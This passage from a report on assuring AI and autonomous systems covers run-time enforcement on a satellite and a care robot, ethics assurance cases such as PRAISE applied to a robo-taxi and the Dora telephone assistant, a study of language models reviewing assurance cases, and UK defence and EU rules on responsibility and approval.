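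Six minutes could be useful, but this was one event, and the result gives no false-alarm rate. An operator would also need to know how far the prediction must fall before reacting. The network hadn't malfunctioned; it gave up accurate pointing to stay away from the Sun, as intended. With limits of 30 and 45 degrees, no direction satisfies both requirements once the Sun is within 15 degrees of the chosen direction. Someone who knows the orbit can calculate well in advance when that will happen. The monitor wouldn't add much unless it outperformed this calculation or warned of failures that geometry can't predict.

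Hobbs and colleagues describe run-time assurance as the other half of their method but leave its performance to a later paper. The flight therefore shows that this network could stay within the Sun limit in the conditions it met, but provides no evidence that a separate mechanism would have stopped a network that didn't.

### Nine rules on a care robot

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues apply the same idea to ethical rules in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (April 2026). Their robot helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre to exercise and keep to a diet. Nine SLEEC rules, each with a trigger, a response and sometimes exception clauses, govern how it does this. Under one rule, it must refuse a request for medical data if the patient hasn't consented or the person asking has no authority to see them.

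The enforcement software is separate from the robot's own and works in a cycle:

1. A monitor collects sensor readings and turns them into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, a room at 26 °C or more counts as "too warm".
2. An enforcer runs the rules as an executable mathematical model and works out what the robot must do.
3. An executor turns that duty into tasks, such as closing a door or calling a nurse.
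4. The robot's own software carries out those tasks ahead of anything else it had planned.

Staff can replace the rules without rewriting the robot's software, and even while it is running. (Whether such a change should reopen the robot's approval is a separate matter.)

To test the software, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out the correct response to each. The enforcer chose correctly every time. It added a delay of 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, and running the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of that average. They then generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses. Running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but a set of 39 rules, the size of the largest published one they considered, would take only about 15 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot that reminds people to eat.

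The perfect score means less than it seems to, because the test program supplied the conditions directly and the robot didn't have to recognise whether anyone was tired, asleep or in pain. The tests used a small wheeled robot connected to a workstation, chosen partly because its computer is slow. The team tried only one of the nine rules on the humanoid care robot itself. That rule tells the robot to wait one minute before showing the next exercise, but the prototype couldn't yet enforce time limits.

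The tests also took the rules as correct. In the logic that the enforcer uses, an exception clause counts only if the conditions of all the earlier clauses are true as well. The mealtime rule shows what can go wrong:

- If the patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds them.
- If the patient is asleep, the robot wakes them gently and alerts a nurse if that fails within five minutes.
- If the patient is in REM sleep, the robot lets them sleep and informs a nurse.
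- If the patient is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, the robot alerts a nurse.

Because of the order of the clauses, the last one applies only to someone in REM sleep. A patient who is awake, not ready to eat and at risk gets a reminder. The robot's ordinary health monitoring may raise the alarm anyway, but the rule doesn't require it to. If a test's expected answer comes from the same logic, the test will mark the reminder as correct.

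The exercise rule has the same structure, but here it is deliberate. The robot encourages a patient who has done too few repetitions, and checks for physical problems only if it has already encouraged them. De Sanctis and colleagues wanted to avoid needless interruptions and leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary software. That division works only if someone checks that the ordinary software handles severe problems.

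Four academics who had published on SLEEC methods reviewed the rules in interviews and suggested changes. The team chose them for convenience. The reviewers disagreed about whether refusing to share data without consent protects the patient's autonomy or merely follows the law. Nurses and patients might have raised more practical objections, such as not wanting to be woken by a robot.

De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may be incomplete, that the experts' opinions are subjective, and that one controlled set-up may not represent others. They also found a few long delays when the software had just started. Their conclusion that the system "effectively ensures" adherence to ethical principles is still too strong, because they have shown only that it follows nine rules when someone supplies the facts.

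### Measuring a Sun angle and inferring distress

Getting the facts is much easier for a satellite avoiding the Sun, because the Sun's position is known and suitable sensors can measure which way the satellite faces. If the measurement could be wrong by 2 degrees, the operator can enforce a limit of 47 degrees instead of 45. Gyroscopes alone are not enough, because they measure changes in direction but not where the Sun is. The satellite in the LeLaR experiments tracked its turns using only gyroscopes.

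The care robot's conditions vary more in how directly it can check them. It can read the room temperature from a thermometer and look up whether a patient has signed a consent form, but it has to infer REM sleep from smartwatch data, and whether someone is "particularly distressed" from their voice, face or behaviour. Whether a patient understood the consent form is even harder to determine. For these inferred conditions, the operator can't simply add two degrees, because people may disagree about the right answer.

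Suppose a patient is very distressed at 20 of 1,000 meals. A hypothetical detector identifies 18 of those cases but also raises a false alarm at a tenth of the other meals, or 98 times, so only 18 of its 116 reports of distress are correct. How much harm the false alarms do depends on the rule. The care robot's diet rule lets a distressed patient have a different meal that still fits the diet, so they do little harm. In the dressing robot's rule, distress overrides privacy, so the same errors could lead the robot to open the curtains 98 times on undressed people who weren't distressed.

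An operator should therefore test the detector and the rule together, with the people whose state the detector has to recognise. Where a mistake would be serious, the robot can ask the person or call a member of staff instead of acting on the inference. Asking takes time and can be a nuisance, and it doesn't help with someone who can't answer.

The invented fleet's collision threshold is harder to check than the Sun angle but easier to check than distress, because a collision probability is a number but only an estimate. Run-time assurance can reject a new path if its estimated risk is too high. It can also check the age of the tracking data exactly, because that needs only a clock, and it can alert staff and request a new measurement when the data are too old. It can't guarantee that the operator replaces 95% of cancelled emergency images within 12 hours, because that requirement is a rate,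 like the limit on missed manoeuvres.

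## Arguing that the system is ethically acceptable

The operator of the invented fleet now has requirements, test results and a mechanism that can block a dangerous manoeuvre. Whoever approves the fleet still needs to know why these are enough. An assurance case sets out that reasoning, and it can be very long. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). Readers can lose track of an argument that long, so engineers often draw it as a diagram.

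### Goals, strategies and evidence

The most widely used notation for assurance cases is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied how people justify claims outside formal logic. In such arguments, a well-supported conclusion can still be false. Likewise, an assurance case gives reasons to believe its top claim, but someone may later find stronger reasons to reject it.

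| Element | Symbol | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal (G) | Rectangle | A claim that is either true or false |
| Strategy (S) | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution (Sn) | Circle | A reference to evidence |
| Context (C) | Rounded rectangle | A definition, or the setting in which the goal applies |
| Assumption (A), justification (J) | Oval | Something taken as true, or a reason for a choice |

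Solid arrowheads lead from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow ones lead to context. A hollow diamond under a goal means that nobody has supported it yet. For the invented fleet's limit on missed manoeuvres, part of the diagram might look like this in text form:

```
G1   The fleet misses no more than 1 in 300 needed manoeuvres
     C1   At least 30 minutes' warning; recent tracking data
     S1   Argue separately over the decision and the thrusters
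          A1   A manoeuvre fails only if one of these fails
          G2   The model misses no more than 1 in 429
               Sn1  1,284 independent trials without a miss
          G3   The thrusters fail in no more than 1 firing in 1,000
               Sn2  2,995 independent firings without a failure
```

The arithmetic is right, but assumption A1 is doubtful. Even if the model decides correctly and the thrusters work, a computer restart could lose the command before it reaches the thrusters. A reviewer can point to A1 in the diagram and ask for evidence, but might overlook it in a long report if it appeared in a paragraph about test methods.

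Safety cases spread partly because of accidents. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and after Lord Cullen's public inquiry Britain required safety cases for its offshore industry. The car industry adopted them because of the complexity of vehicle electronics and their supply chains. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that leading frontier AI developers now also include safety cases in their safety policies.

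### PRAISE and the robo-taxi

PRAISE, short for principles-based ethics assurance, is a template for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable as well as safe. Porter and colleagues offer it partly to answer Munn's complaint that principles are too vague to guide anyone. They illustrate it with a hypothetical driverless taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide.

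The top goal is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. Porter and colleagues define acceptable use as use that no affected party could reasonably reject. They assess the use of a system because this covers both a well-designed system that people misuse and a well-used system that was developed unethically.

The word "reasonably" matters because anyone can object to anything. The definition comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, and it assumes people who want more than their own advantage and seek an arrangement that others with the same attitude could also accept. On this view, a driver who objects to losing a living without compensation is probably being reasonable, while a taxi company that objects to any competition is not.

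The team first has to show what kind of benefit each group receives, how likely the benefit is, how important it is to that group, and how somebody will check that it continues. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The argument about harm has the same structure, with severity in place of importance, and covers psychological, economic and environmental harm as well as injury.

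The argument about human autonomy concerns only people in direct contact with the system, including some of the workers who build it. It has five parts:

- The system doesn't unduly push people into behaviour they wouldn't choose.
- It doesn't deceive or misinform them.
- It responds to the features of a situation that they would consider relevant. A lone passenger at night, for example, might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party.
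- They can give or refuse informed consent. Where asking everyone isn't feasible, a trustworthy regulator may consent for them.
- They can physically stop or avoid the system if it goes wrong, or it can stop safely by itself.

Each argument fills its own table. This one combines some of the robo-taxi examples:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Constraint on human autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
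| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Sharing a car with people they would avoid |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, especially if the software recognises some people less well; filming by the cars | Changes to their daily habits; no way to stop a faulty car |
| Human taxi drivers | None so far | Loss of work | Much the same as for other road users |
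| Developer and operator | Mainly money | Financial, legal and reputational loss | Not considered |

The justice argument uses all three tables and has three steps. First, the team removes unacceptable combinations of roles. A combination is unacceptable if a group bears risk and gains nothing, if a group gains only a little and isn't compensated, or if anyone exposed to risk has their human autonomy unduly constrained. The taxi drivers' row fails at this step. If the team can't remove such a combination by changing the system, its use or its surroundings, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system.

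The team then looks for existing inequalities that the service would entrench. Passengers as a whole may benefit even if disabled people can't get into the cars. If the service displaces cheaper transport, residents on low incomes may have to travel further to find transport they can afford. An average over all passengers or residents would hide both problems.

Finally, the team and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, seek agreement through reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. They compare their judgements about particular cases with ethical principles and with technical, legal and financial facts, and adjust whichever seems least defensible until the whole is coherent. In the robo-taxi example, residents might accept the service if the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service when the air gets worse, and the drivers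 receive retraining or other work.

Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that real participants could reason this way, so they ask participants to share the aim of reaching an acceptable result and suggest that an independent person, such as an ethicist, hold them to it. This helps prevent a powerful company from dominating the meeting. It does less to address the stopping rule, under which discussion ends when no party has to make an "unpalatable" compromise. An operator may find it unpalatable to pay for retraining even if fairness requires it.

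### Why transparency supports the argument and responsibility is missing

PRAISE treats transparency as a supporting principle because its value depends on what people do with the information. Transparency can also do harm, for instance when a developer hides a problem in a mass of documents, or when someone uses information about passengers against them.

Porter and colleagues distinguish transparency about the machine from transparency about the people who made decisions about it. If the robo-taxis repeatedly fail to hand control to a human operator in one part of the city, investigators need to know what the software detected there, but also who removed certain images from the training data, and why. To judge whether the information is good enough, Porter and colleagues borrow four rules of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice, which require information to be true, relevant, clear,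 and neither too much nor too little. They admit that nobody yet knows how to determine the right amount.

This covers only half of explicability, which also requires accountability. Porter and colleagues leave responsibility out because it is complex and needs its own methods, particularly from law. They expect a separate responsibility argument to connect with PRAISE eventually. The gap is a problem because the justice argument often depends on promises. A case can record that the taxi drivers will receive retraining without establishing who must provide it if the operator goes bankrupt.

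### Dora, a telephone assistant for patients

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) describes the first real application of PRAISE, worked through in four workshops. The application was to Dora, an AI system that phones hospital patients to discuss their symptoms, most often after cataract surgery. Dora was already in routine use at 12 NHS trusts at the time.

They found good evidence for several benefits. In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls, 742 patients completed the call, and 60% of them no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. Even patients who can't use Dora, for example because they don't speak English, may benefit a little. On one cataract pathway, the average wait for follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three or four because clinicians had more time.

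The less expected findings were about clinicians. If Dora handles the easy patients, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out faster, and trainees lose practice in routine conversations. Individual clinicians also have little say in whether their hospital uses Dora. Once Dora has a list of patients, clinicians have less opportunity to intervene, because the system's main advantage is that it can call, say, 80 people at once. Yet they could still get the blame when something goes wrong. Kaas and colleagues thought these risks had been examined less thoroughly than those to patients, hospitals or the developer. They suggested clarifying who is responsible, offering patients a call from a human, and giving them a number to ring with concerns.

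Ordinary safety analysis might well have missed the clinicians' position, so this is some evidence that PRAISE helps people notice such issues. It is weaker evidence that Dora is acceptable. Half of the six authors worked for Ufonia, the company that makes Dora, and the team planned to bring in patient representatives and frontline clinicians at later workshops. The team concluded that Dora doesn't clearly create an unacceptable combination of roles, but only by assuming that the constraints on patients and clinicians aren't "undue", a question it had been unable to settle.

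The risk table also lacks a baseline. In one study, Dora identified 94% of the patients whom an eye specialist thought needed attention, with a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 98%. Whether missing about 6% is tolerable depends partly on how many a nurse would miss over the telephone, a comparison that Kaas and colleagues list as still to be explored. The problem is common. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare AI with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified.

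The University of York presents Dora on its website as its example of PRAISE in action, but the published results remain interim and don't show whether any hospital adopted the suggested changes. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining PRAISE with York's methods for autonomous systems and machine-learning components in an argument about the whole system. This should make it harder to leave ethics in a separate document that the engineers never read, but it isn't a further test of PRAISE.

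### The justice argument for the invented fleet

In the invented example, 100 of the fleet's 1,000 approaches involve the university's satellite. Suppose another 300 involve three small satellites without thrusters, 100 for each, which belong to a start-up. The remaining 600 involve debris and dead satellites. If the fleet only just meets its target of 0.001 expected collisions a year, and every approach carries an equal share of the risk, the result is:

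| Group | Who benefits | Who bears collision risk (chance a year) | Who must move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet's operator | Earns money from images | 1 in 1,000 for the fleet, 1 in 200,000 for an average satellite | At least 999 times, about five per satellite |
| Image customers | Receive images, including in emergencies | None directly | Never |
| University | No benefit | 1 in 10,000 | At most once |
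| Start-up | No benefit | 1 in 10,000 for each satellite | Cannot move |
| Future users of the orbits | No benefit | Debris from any collision | Whenever debris comes close |

The operator bears the largest total risk, but it chose that risk, earns money from it and spreads it over 200 satellites. Each of the four outside satellites is 20 times as likely to be in one of these collisions as an average satellite in the fleet. The university, the start-up and the future users all bear risk and gain nothing, so under PRAISE the operator has to change something before it flies.

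The operator could give the university free images for research. Better collision warnings would be useless to the start-up, so the operator offers to insure the start-up's satellites against collisions with the fleet. If each satellite is worth $2 million, the average payout is only $600 a year. Refusing is hard to justify when the cost is so low, although the money wouldn't bring back a lost mission.

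Future users can't negotiate, though someone can represent them. The operator can promise to remove its satellites promptly at the end of their lives, but this reduces a harm to future users without giving them a benefit. Read strictly, PRAISE would forbid almost any launch, because every satellite adds some risk for people who gain nothing from it. When discussing harm, Porter and colleagues accept that a small, improbable risk can be justifiable, such as the risk of driving carefully to the shops. Their rule against groups that bear only risk has no such exception and needs one, along with a limit on how much risk may build up from many small ones.

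The operator next looks for inequalities that the fleet would entrench. The university's small team works office hours, and the start-up couldn't afford thrusters, so any rule that relies on a quick reply or a manoeuvre favours richer operators. The board therefore decides that the fleet will always give way outside the university's office hours. It also has a person check every approach to a satellite that can't move, which requires 300 checks a year, fewer than one a day. If the checks catch half of the manoeuvres the software would miss, and completed manoeuvres leave no risk, the yearly risk to each of the start-up's satellites falls to 1 in 20,000.

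These changes also remove one of the university's reasons for demanding two days' notice. The fleet now always gives way at weekends, so a late message no longer requires the university to act. The university still dislikes the two-hour line, because a surprise manoeuvre can spoil plans for later encounters. The discussion has separated these two reasons, and the operator can fully address only the first.

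### Disagreement over what is reasonable

The remaining objection shows a difficulty in the top goal, which is a claim about what people could reasonably reject. Whether people actually agree neither proves nor disproves that claim. If the university refuses to agree, the operator can reply that the refusal is unreasonable and the goal still holds. If everyone agrees, some of them may have given in because they were tired or needed the operator's goodwill.

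Critics of Scanlon also argue that nobody can tell whether an objection is reasonable without already having a view about what is fair, in which case the definition adds little. His defenders answer that the definition restricts the argument, because people have to compare the strongest objection that any individual has to each option and can't add up small gains to a crowd. In Scanlon's own example, a technician is trapped in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the technician should be rescued, however many people are watching.

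Risk makes such comparisons harder. The start-up has only a weak complaint about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision each year, but a strong one if a collision happens and it loses a third of its satellites. Philosophers disagree about which complaint counts. If only the earlier one does, an industry could expose 10,000 satellites to the same risk without anyone having a strong complaint, although there would be about a 63% chance of losing at least one each year. If the later one counts, many ordinary activities become hard to justify. Two careful people could therefore fill in the tables the same way and still disagree about whether the top goal is met.

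A more modest goal would be that the operator consulted every group on the list, recorded each objection, and either met it or gave a reason that others can examine. This is easier to check and more useful than a claim about hypothetical agreement, because an outsider can see whether anyone is missing from the list and judge the operator's reasons. It doesn't, however, establish that the fleet is acceptable. Choosing who goes on the list is also a moral decision. Porter and colleagues ask whether it should include people who mine the minerals or label the training images, and warn that a narrow scope can become wilful blindness.

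### An assurance case for a copy of UK airspace

Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) leaves more of these choices to the team. The team chooses its own top claim, breaks it into claims about particular properties, and attaches evidence, assumptions and justifications to each. These elements are close to those of GSN. TEA belongs to a line of work that Christopher Burr and David Leslie set out in *Ethical Assurance* (2021), and its developers now offer an open-source tool for building cases together. An earlier project, which began in April 2023 according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, concerned digital healthcare.

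*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper et al., 2026) applies this approach to a digital twin of UK airspace, a virtual copy based on real flight data that researchers use to train and test AI air traffic controllers. The top claim is that the twin has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses. Four strategies support this claim by following the data through the system, from the incoming records to the virtual airspace, the prediction of flight paths, and the connection to the AI controllers.

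Keane and colleagues show two branches in detail. The first covers GPT-5, which writes practice scenarios. Because a scenario that ignores its instructions is useless, they require a perfect score on a set of benchmarks. GPT-5 achieves this on the benchmarks without conflicts between aircraft when a feedback loop points out its errors. The second covers predictions of how Boeing 737-800s descend. They measure the largest gap between the predicted and real cumulative distributions, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely separate, and get values of 0.145 to 0.159. They set no pass mark because the standard model produces only a single path, so they have nothing to compare with. As a starting point, they check whether the distributions appear similar and whether their own model is improving.

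Keane and colleagues are open about the fact that some of their claims have no threshold. Readers can see which claims do, which is a real advantage of the method, but a claim without a threshold can't fail. Keane and colleagues don't yet claim to have assured the digital twin, and describe the case as a map of the evidence that someone still has to produce.

Despite the method's name, this case leaves out ethics, safety, security and explainability. That is defensible for a research tool, and Keane and colleagues say that operational use would need a safety argument. The omission also shows the main difference between TEA and PRAISE. A team using TEA can choose a narrow claim and support it well, whereas a team using PRAISE has to consider who loses, even if it has no good way to measure the loss. The invented operator could use both, with a TEA-style case for its collision simulator as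 evidence in PRAISE's argument about harm, but it should not let a customer mistake the simulator's case for a judgement on the fleet.

### Cases that confirm a decision

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that careful work on the case would have revealed the design flaws behind the fire. The people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the case as paperwork to document that safety, and left many hazards unresolved.

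Any assurance case is at risk of confirmation bias, since the people writing it start with the conclusion and look for support. The risk may be greater for an ethics case, because a company seldom begins one before it has invested in the product. For example, the University of York evaluated PRAISE on a system that 12 trusts were already using.

One remedy is to search for defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt a claim. GSN has an extension for drawing them, which distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is an argument that the claim is false. For the invented fleet, this might be a record of three missed manoeuvres in 500 approaches, nearly twice the allowed rate. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even though the claim may still be true. An example would be finding that the 1,284 "independent" trials are small variations on 90 recordings.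 If an author can't name a serious defeater, a reviewer should suspect that nobody looked for one. People who bear the risk are good at finding defeaters. The start-up, for instance, would quickly notice that the fleet's justice requirement ignores satellites that can't move.

Independent review is the other usual remedy. In the process Yu and colleagues describe, the developer writes and checks the case, and a certifying authority decides whether to accept it. Under the GSN standard, reviewers first work out what the argument is, then check its structure for faults such as circular reasoning, then check that the wording is complete and clear, and finally try to defeat it. The order matters because a reviewer who has to find the argument in hundreds of pages may run out of time and comment mainly on the presentation.

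The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser too, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had supported it without reading the reports. An independent reviewer is useful only if they also have time, access to the evidence and permission to reject the case. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter cases, written by people who know the system, and proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would start with the dangers.

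### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing assurance cases takes a lot of expert time, so Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four published assurance cases, including one for an infusion pump and one for part of a self-driving car. Each model reviewed each case on each of the four tasks, with three styles of instruction and five repetitions, which gave 960 reviews. One researcher graded every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on how informative, coherent and useful it was, using guidelines agreed with a colleague.

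DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, 1.95, when given a worked example and step-by-step instructions, and GPT-4o had the worst, 3.59, with plain instructions. In one review, GPT-4.1 found every duplicated label in the infusion pump's case, a tedious job that people do badly. But all four models sometimes invented problems or overlooked goals that had no support. In one review, Gemini reported that a goal lacked evidence when it had some, apparently because another goal had the same label. The models' own ratings of the cases averaged around the middle of the scale, but the models agreed with one another little better than chance, and sometimes worse.

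Current models are far more capable than these four, so the grades are a poor guide to what a model could do now. A more lasting problem is that Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they couldn't measure how many the models missed, which is what a certifying authority most needs to know. They also gave the models the arguments without the supporting documents, and the models' output then included complaints about material they hadn't seen. A model that reads only the diagram is in much the same position as the Nimrod's adviser. The invented operator could use a model to look for duplicate labels, unsupported goals and possible defeaters, while people read the evidence and decide.

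### Measuring confidence and results

Even an honest reviewer has trouble stating how much confidence a whole case deserves. Suppose a case needs ten sub-claims to be true and the reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the reviewer doesn't know how they depend on one another, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. A reviewer could therefore approve or reject the same system on the same evidence, depending on how they assume the sub-claims are related.

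In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed many proposed methods for calculating confidence in an argument and showed that they can give implausible results. Supporters had usually offered an example in which the answer looked sensible, without testing the method properly. A single number would be even harder to defend for ethics, because uncertainty about whether a burden is fair is a different kind of uncertainty from whether a thruster works. It is better to give statistical confidence where trials support it, and otherwise to list the remaining defeaters and who would suffer if they proved right.

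There is little evidence that assurance cases lead to better outcomes. A 2017 report for NASA by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill drew on more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. Interviews can show how engineers think cases help, but not whether systems with cases have fewer accidents. Accident statistics are also hard to interpret. Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations after Piper Alpha, including one to move offshore safety to a different regulator, so nobody could credit a later improvement to safety cases alone.

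Porter and colleagues propose testing whether people can use PRAISE, whether it finds issues that other methods miss, and whether it leads to changes that make a system's effects fairer. The Dora workshops offer encouraging evidence on the first two, but they had no comparison group. Two teams could review the same system, one with PRAISE and one with an ordinary ethics review, and an independent panel could then compare the problems they found. A year later, someone would have to check which of the recommended changes the developer had made and ask the affected groups whether they were better off.

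## Assigning responsibility, meeting the law and keeping approval current

The hypothetical operator has promised to insure the start-up's satellites, to have a person check 300 approaches a year, and to give way outside the university's office hours. Requirements on the organisation can specify who must keep such promises. They must also cover what happens after approval, because the evidence comes from the system that engineers tested, and the fleet will keep changing.

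### Who owns a risk and who may stop the system

The owner of a risk should be someone who can pay to reduce it or decide not to use the system. Organisations may be tempted to name the person who works most closely with the machine. A night-shift controller who can't buy better tracking data or delay a software update is easy to blame but can't usefully own the risk. Blanchard and colleagues describe a US Department of Defense plan that gives each action an office with primary responsibility and an estimated timeline.

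An independent reviewer may struggle to see all the evidence when a supplier built the model. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with people involved in certifying machinery, proposes that the supplier, manufacturer and operator work on one assurance case together. The supplier could then hide the internal details of its part to protect its intellectual property, but the reviewer would have to trust a summary. An operator can reduce this problem by writing access for the reviewer into the contract before it buys. Ideally, different auditors would also reach the same verdict on a case, but the people consulted for the paper had trouble finding objective criteria for reaching a verdict.

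More people should be able to stop a system than to restart it. A needless stop usually costs less than a dangerous delay, but restarting means accepting the risk again. If someone stops the invented fleet's avoidance software, staff have to plan the manoeuvres by hand. The operator assigns the jobs like this:

| Job | Who does it in the invented fleet | What they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own the collision risk | The chief operating officer | A budget for tracking and thrusters; power to withdraw the software |
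| Review the assurance case | An outside assessor, paid whatever the verdict | All test records; the right to refuse |
| Stop the software | Any controller on duty | Enough staff to plan manoeuvres by hand |
| Restart it | The chief operating officer, once the assessor agrees | A written explanation of what went wrong |
| Answer for harm | The company | Insurance; a named contact for other operators |

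The third row is expensive. The fleet receives 20,000 warnings a year, or about 55 a day, of which roughly three need a manoeuvre. If the operator has dismissed the people who used to handle these warnings, its controllers can't safely stop the system because they don't have the staff to take over.

Who pays for damage depends on the law and contracts, not on an internal chart. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the university and the start-up couldn't use it to claim for a lost satellite. They would have to rely on contracts, negligence law and the space treaties.

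### JSP 936, the UK's defence directive

The UK Ministry of Defence turned its five principles into rules for its own staff in a directive, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). V1.1 of Part 1, dated November 2024, appears from the public record to be the version in force. The ministry had issued the directive internally by May 2024, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). On its website, the ministry calls Part 1 its principal policy framework for AI, and a minister relied on the directive in a January 2026 parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026). V1.1 provides for a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026, and a supplier should confirm the current version before signing a contract.

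Part 2, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory. *The UK's AI Principles*, from the same project, describes how a team starts with five questions and records its answers in a log, which the team adds to as it collects data. Outsiders can therefore read the duties in Part 1 but not the full guidance on how to rate a risk.

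Under the principle of responsibility, people remain accountable for what an AI system does, and the ministry rejects the idea that the operator alone carries this. Each contribution to the outcome needs a responsible person, including the correctness of the training data. For every agreed context of use, someone must record how people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable. The main roles are:

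| Role | Duty |
| --- | --- |
| Executive board of each defence organisation | Sends the ministry's second permanent secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence |
| Responsible AI Senior Officer | Ensures that every AI project in the organisation has suitable assurance; accepts the risk when a system arrives from elsewhere |
| Senior Responsible Owner of a project | Tells that officer about any medium-risk or high-risk AI project |
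| Ethics manager and independent ethics assurance | Oversee large projects and those with significant ethical risk |

The last row is the weak one because the ministry only recommends the independent check. An ethics manager may also hold another job, such as safety or quality manager, if they can show enough competence and independence. That is sensible for a small office tool, but an independent check ought to be compulsory for a system that can injure people.

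Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which decides who approves it. The ratings run from minor through moderate, major and severe to critical. Moderate and minor risks stay within the organisation, major ones go to a defence-wide body such as the investment committee, and the gravest go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that contributes to physical attacks gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. (The duty to report "medium or high" risks uses words that don't appear on this scale, so somebody has to decide where medium begins.)

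The ministry bases the level of approval on residual risk, assuming that the controls are in place and working as intended. This saves senior staff from reviewing risks that are already under control, but it can also send a dangerous system to a junior approver. The invented fleet would have about a 26% chance of at least one collision a year without any manoeuvres, and about 0.1% with working controls. If the operator copied the ministry's rule, it would choose the approver based on the 0.1% figure, even though the approver still has to judge whether the controls work. A safer rule would use the risk without controls until an independent reviewer has accepted the evidence that they work.

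AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a plain-text copy in a collection of AI policies, gives the later sections on evidence. A project must have:

- a hazard analysis that covers the dangers AI introduces, with any new hazards passed to the safety process for the whole system
- separate training, test and verification data, with a record of where the data came from
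- tests across the operating domain, including its edges, and a demonstration of safe behaviour outside it
- a statement of each model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses
- proof that a supplier is competent, and an argument for trusting any third-party software inside the product.

Most of this resembles AMLAS, but the directive also forbids a project from adopting AI if imprecise requirements or unpredictable behaviour make the assurance itself too uncertain. A project that can't meet a requirement may still "tailor" it, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk. The cover note describes much of the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state". An approver should ask for the list of tailored requirements first, because the evidence is weakest there.

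A system with unacceptable ethical risks must be halted safely, and one that behaves outside acceptable bounds must be taken out of use until somebody reviews it at the appropriate level. Part 1 doesn't name who gives the order, and appointing a senior officer doesn't settle who may switch off a defence team's system. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the senior officers' first year, describes their role as strategic. They don't build, test or certify systems, and they aren't responsible for assuring or deploying a particular system. Most risks stay with local project owners, who escalate the significant ones.

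By October 2025, 17 defence organisations had nominated such an officer, and more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry calls its implementation "formative", and in their statements all the officers named a shortage of qualified people as the biggest challenge. The report doesn't give the number of systems refused, halted or sent to ministers, which would be better evidence of whether the directive affects decisions. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying Part 1, including whether evidence and argument are adequate. According to the summary in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that the foundation is sound but still lacks methods, guidance and organisational capability.

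### The EU AI Act's high-risk duties

Unlike JSP 936, which binds a ministry's own staff, the EU AI Act is law for companies. Its heaviest duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI used as a regulated product, or as a safety component of one, when the product already needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. The second is AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring, policing and parts of critical infrastructure.

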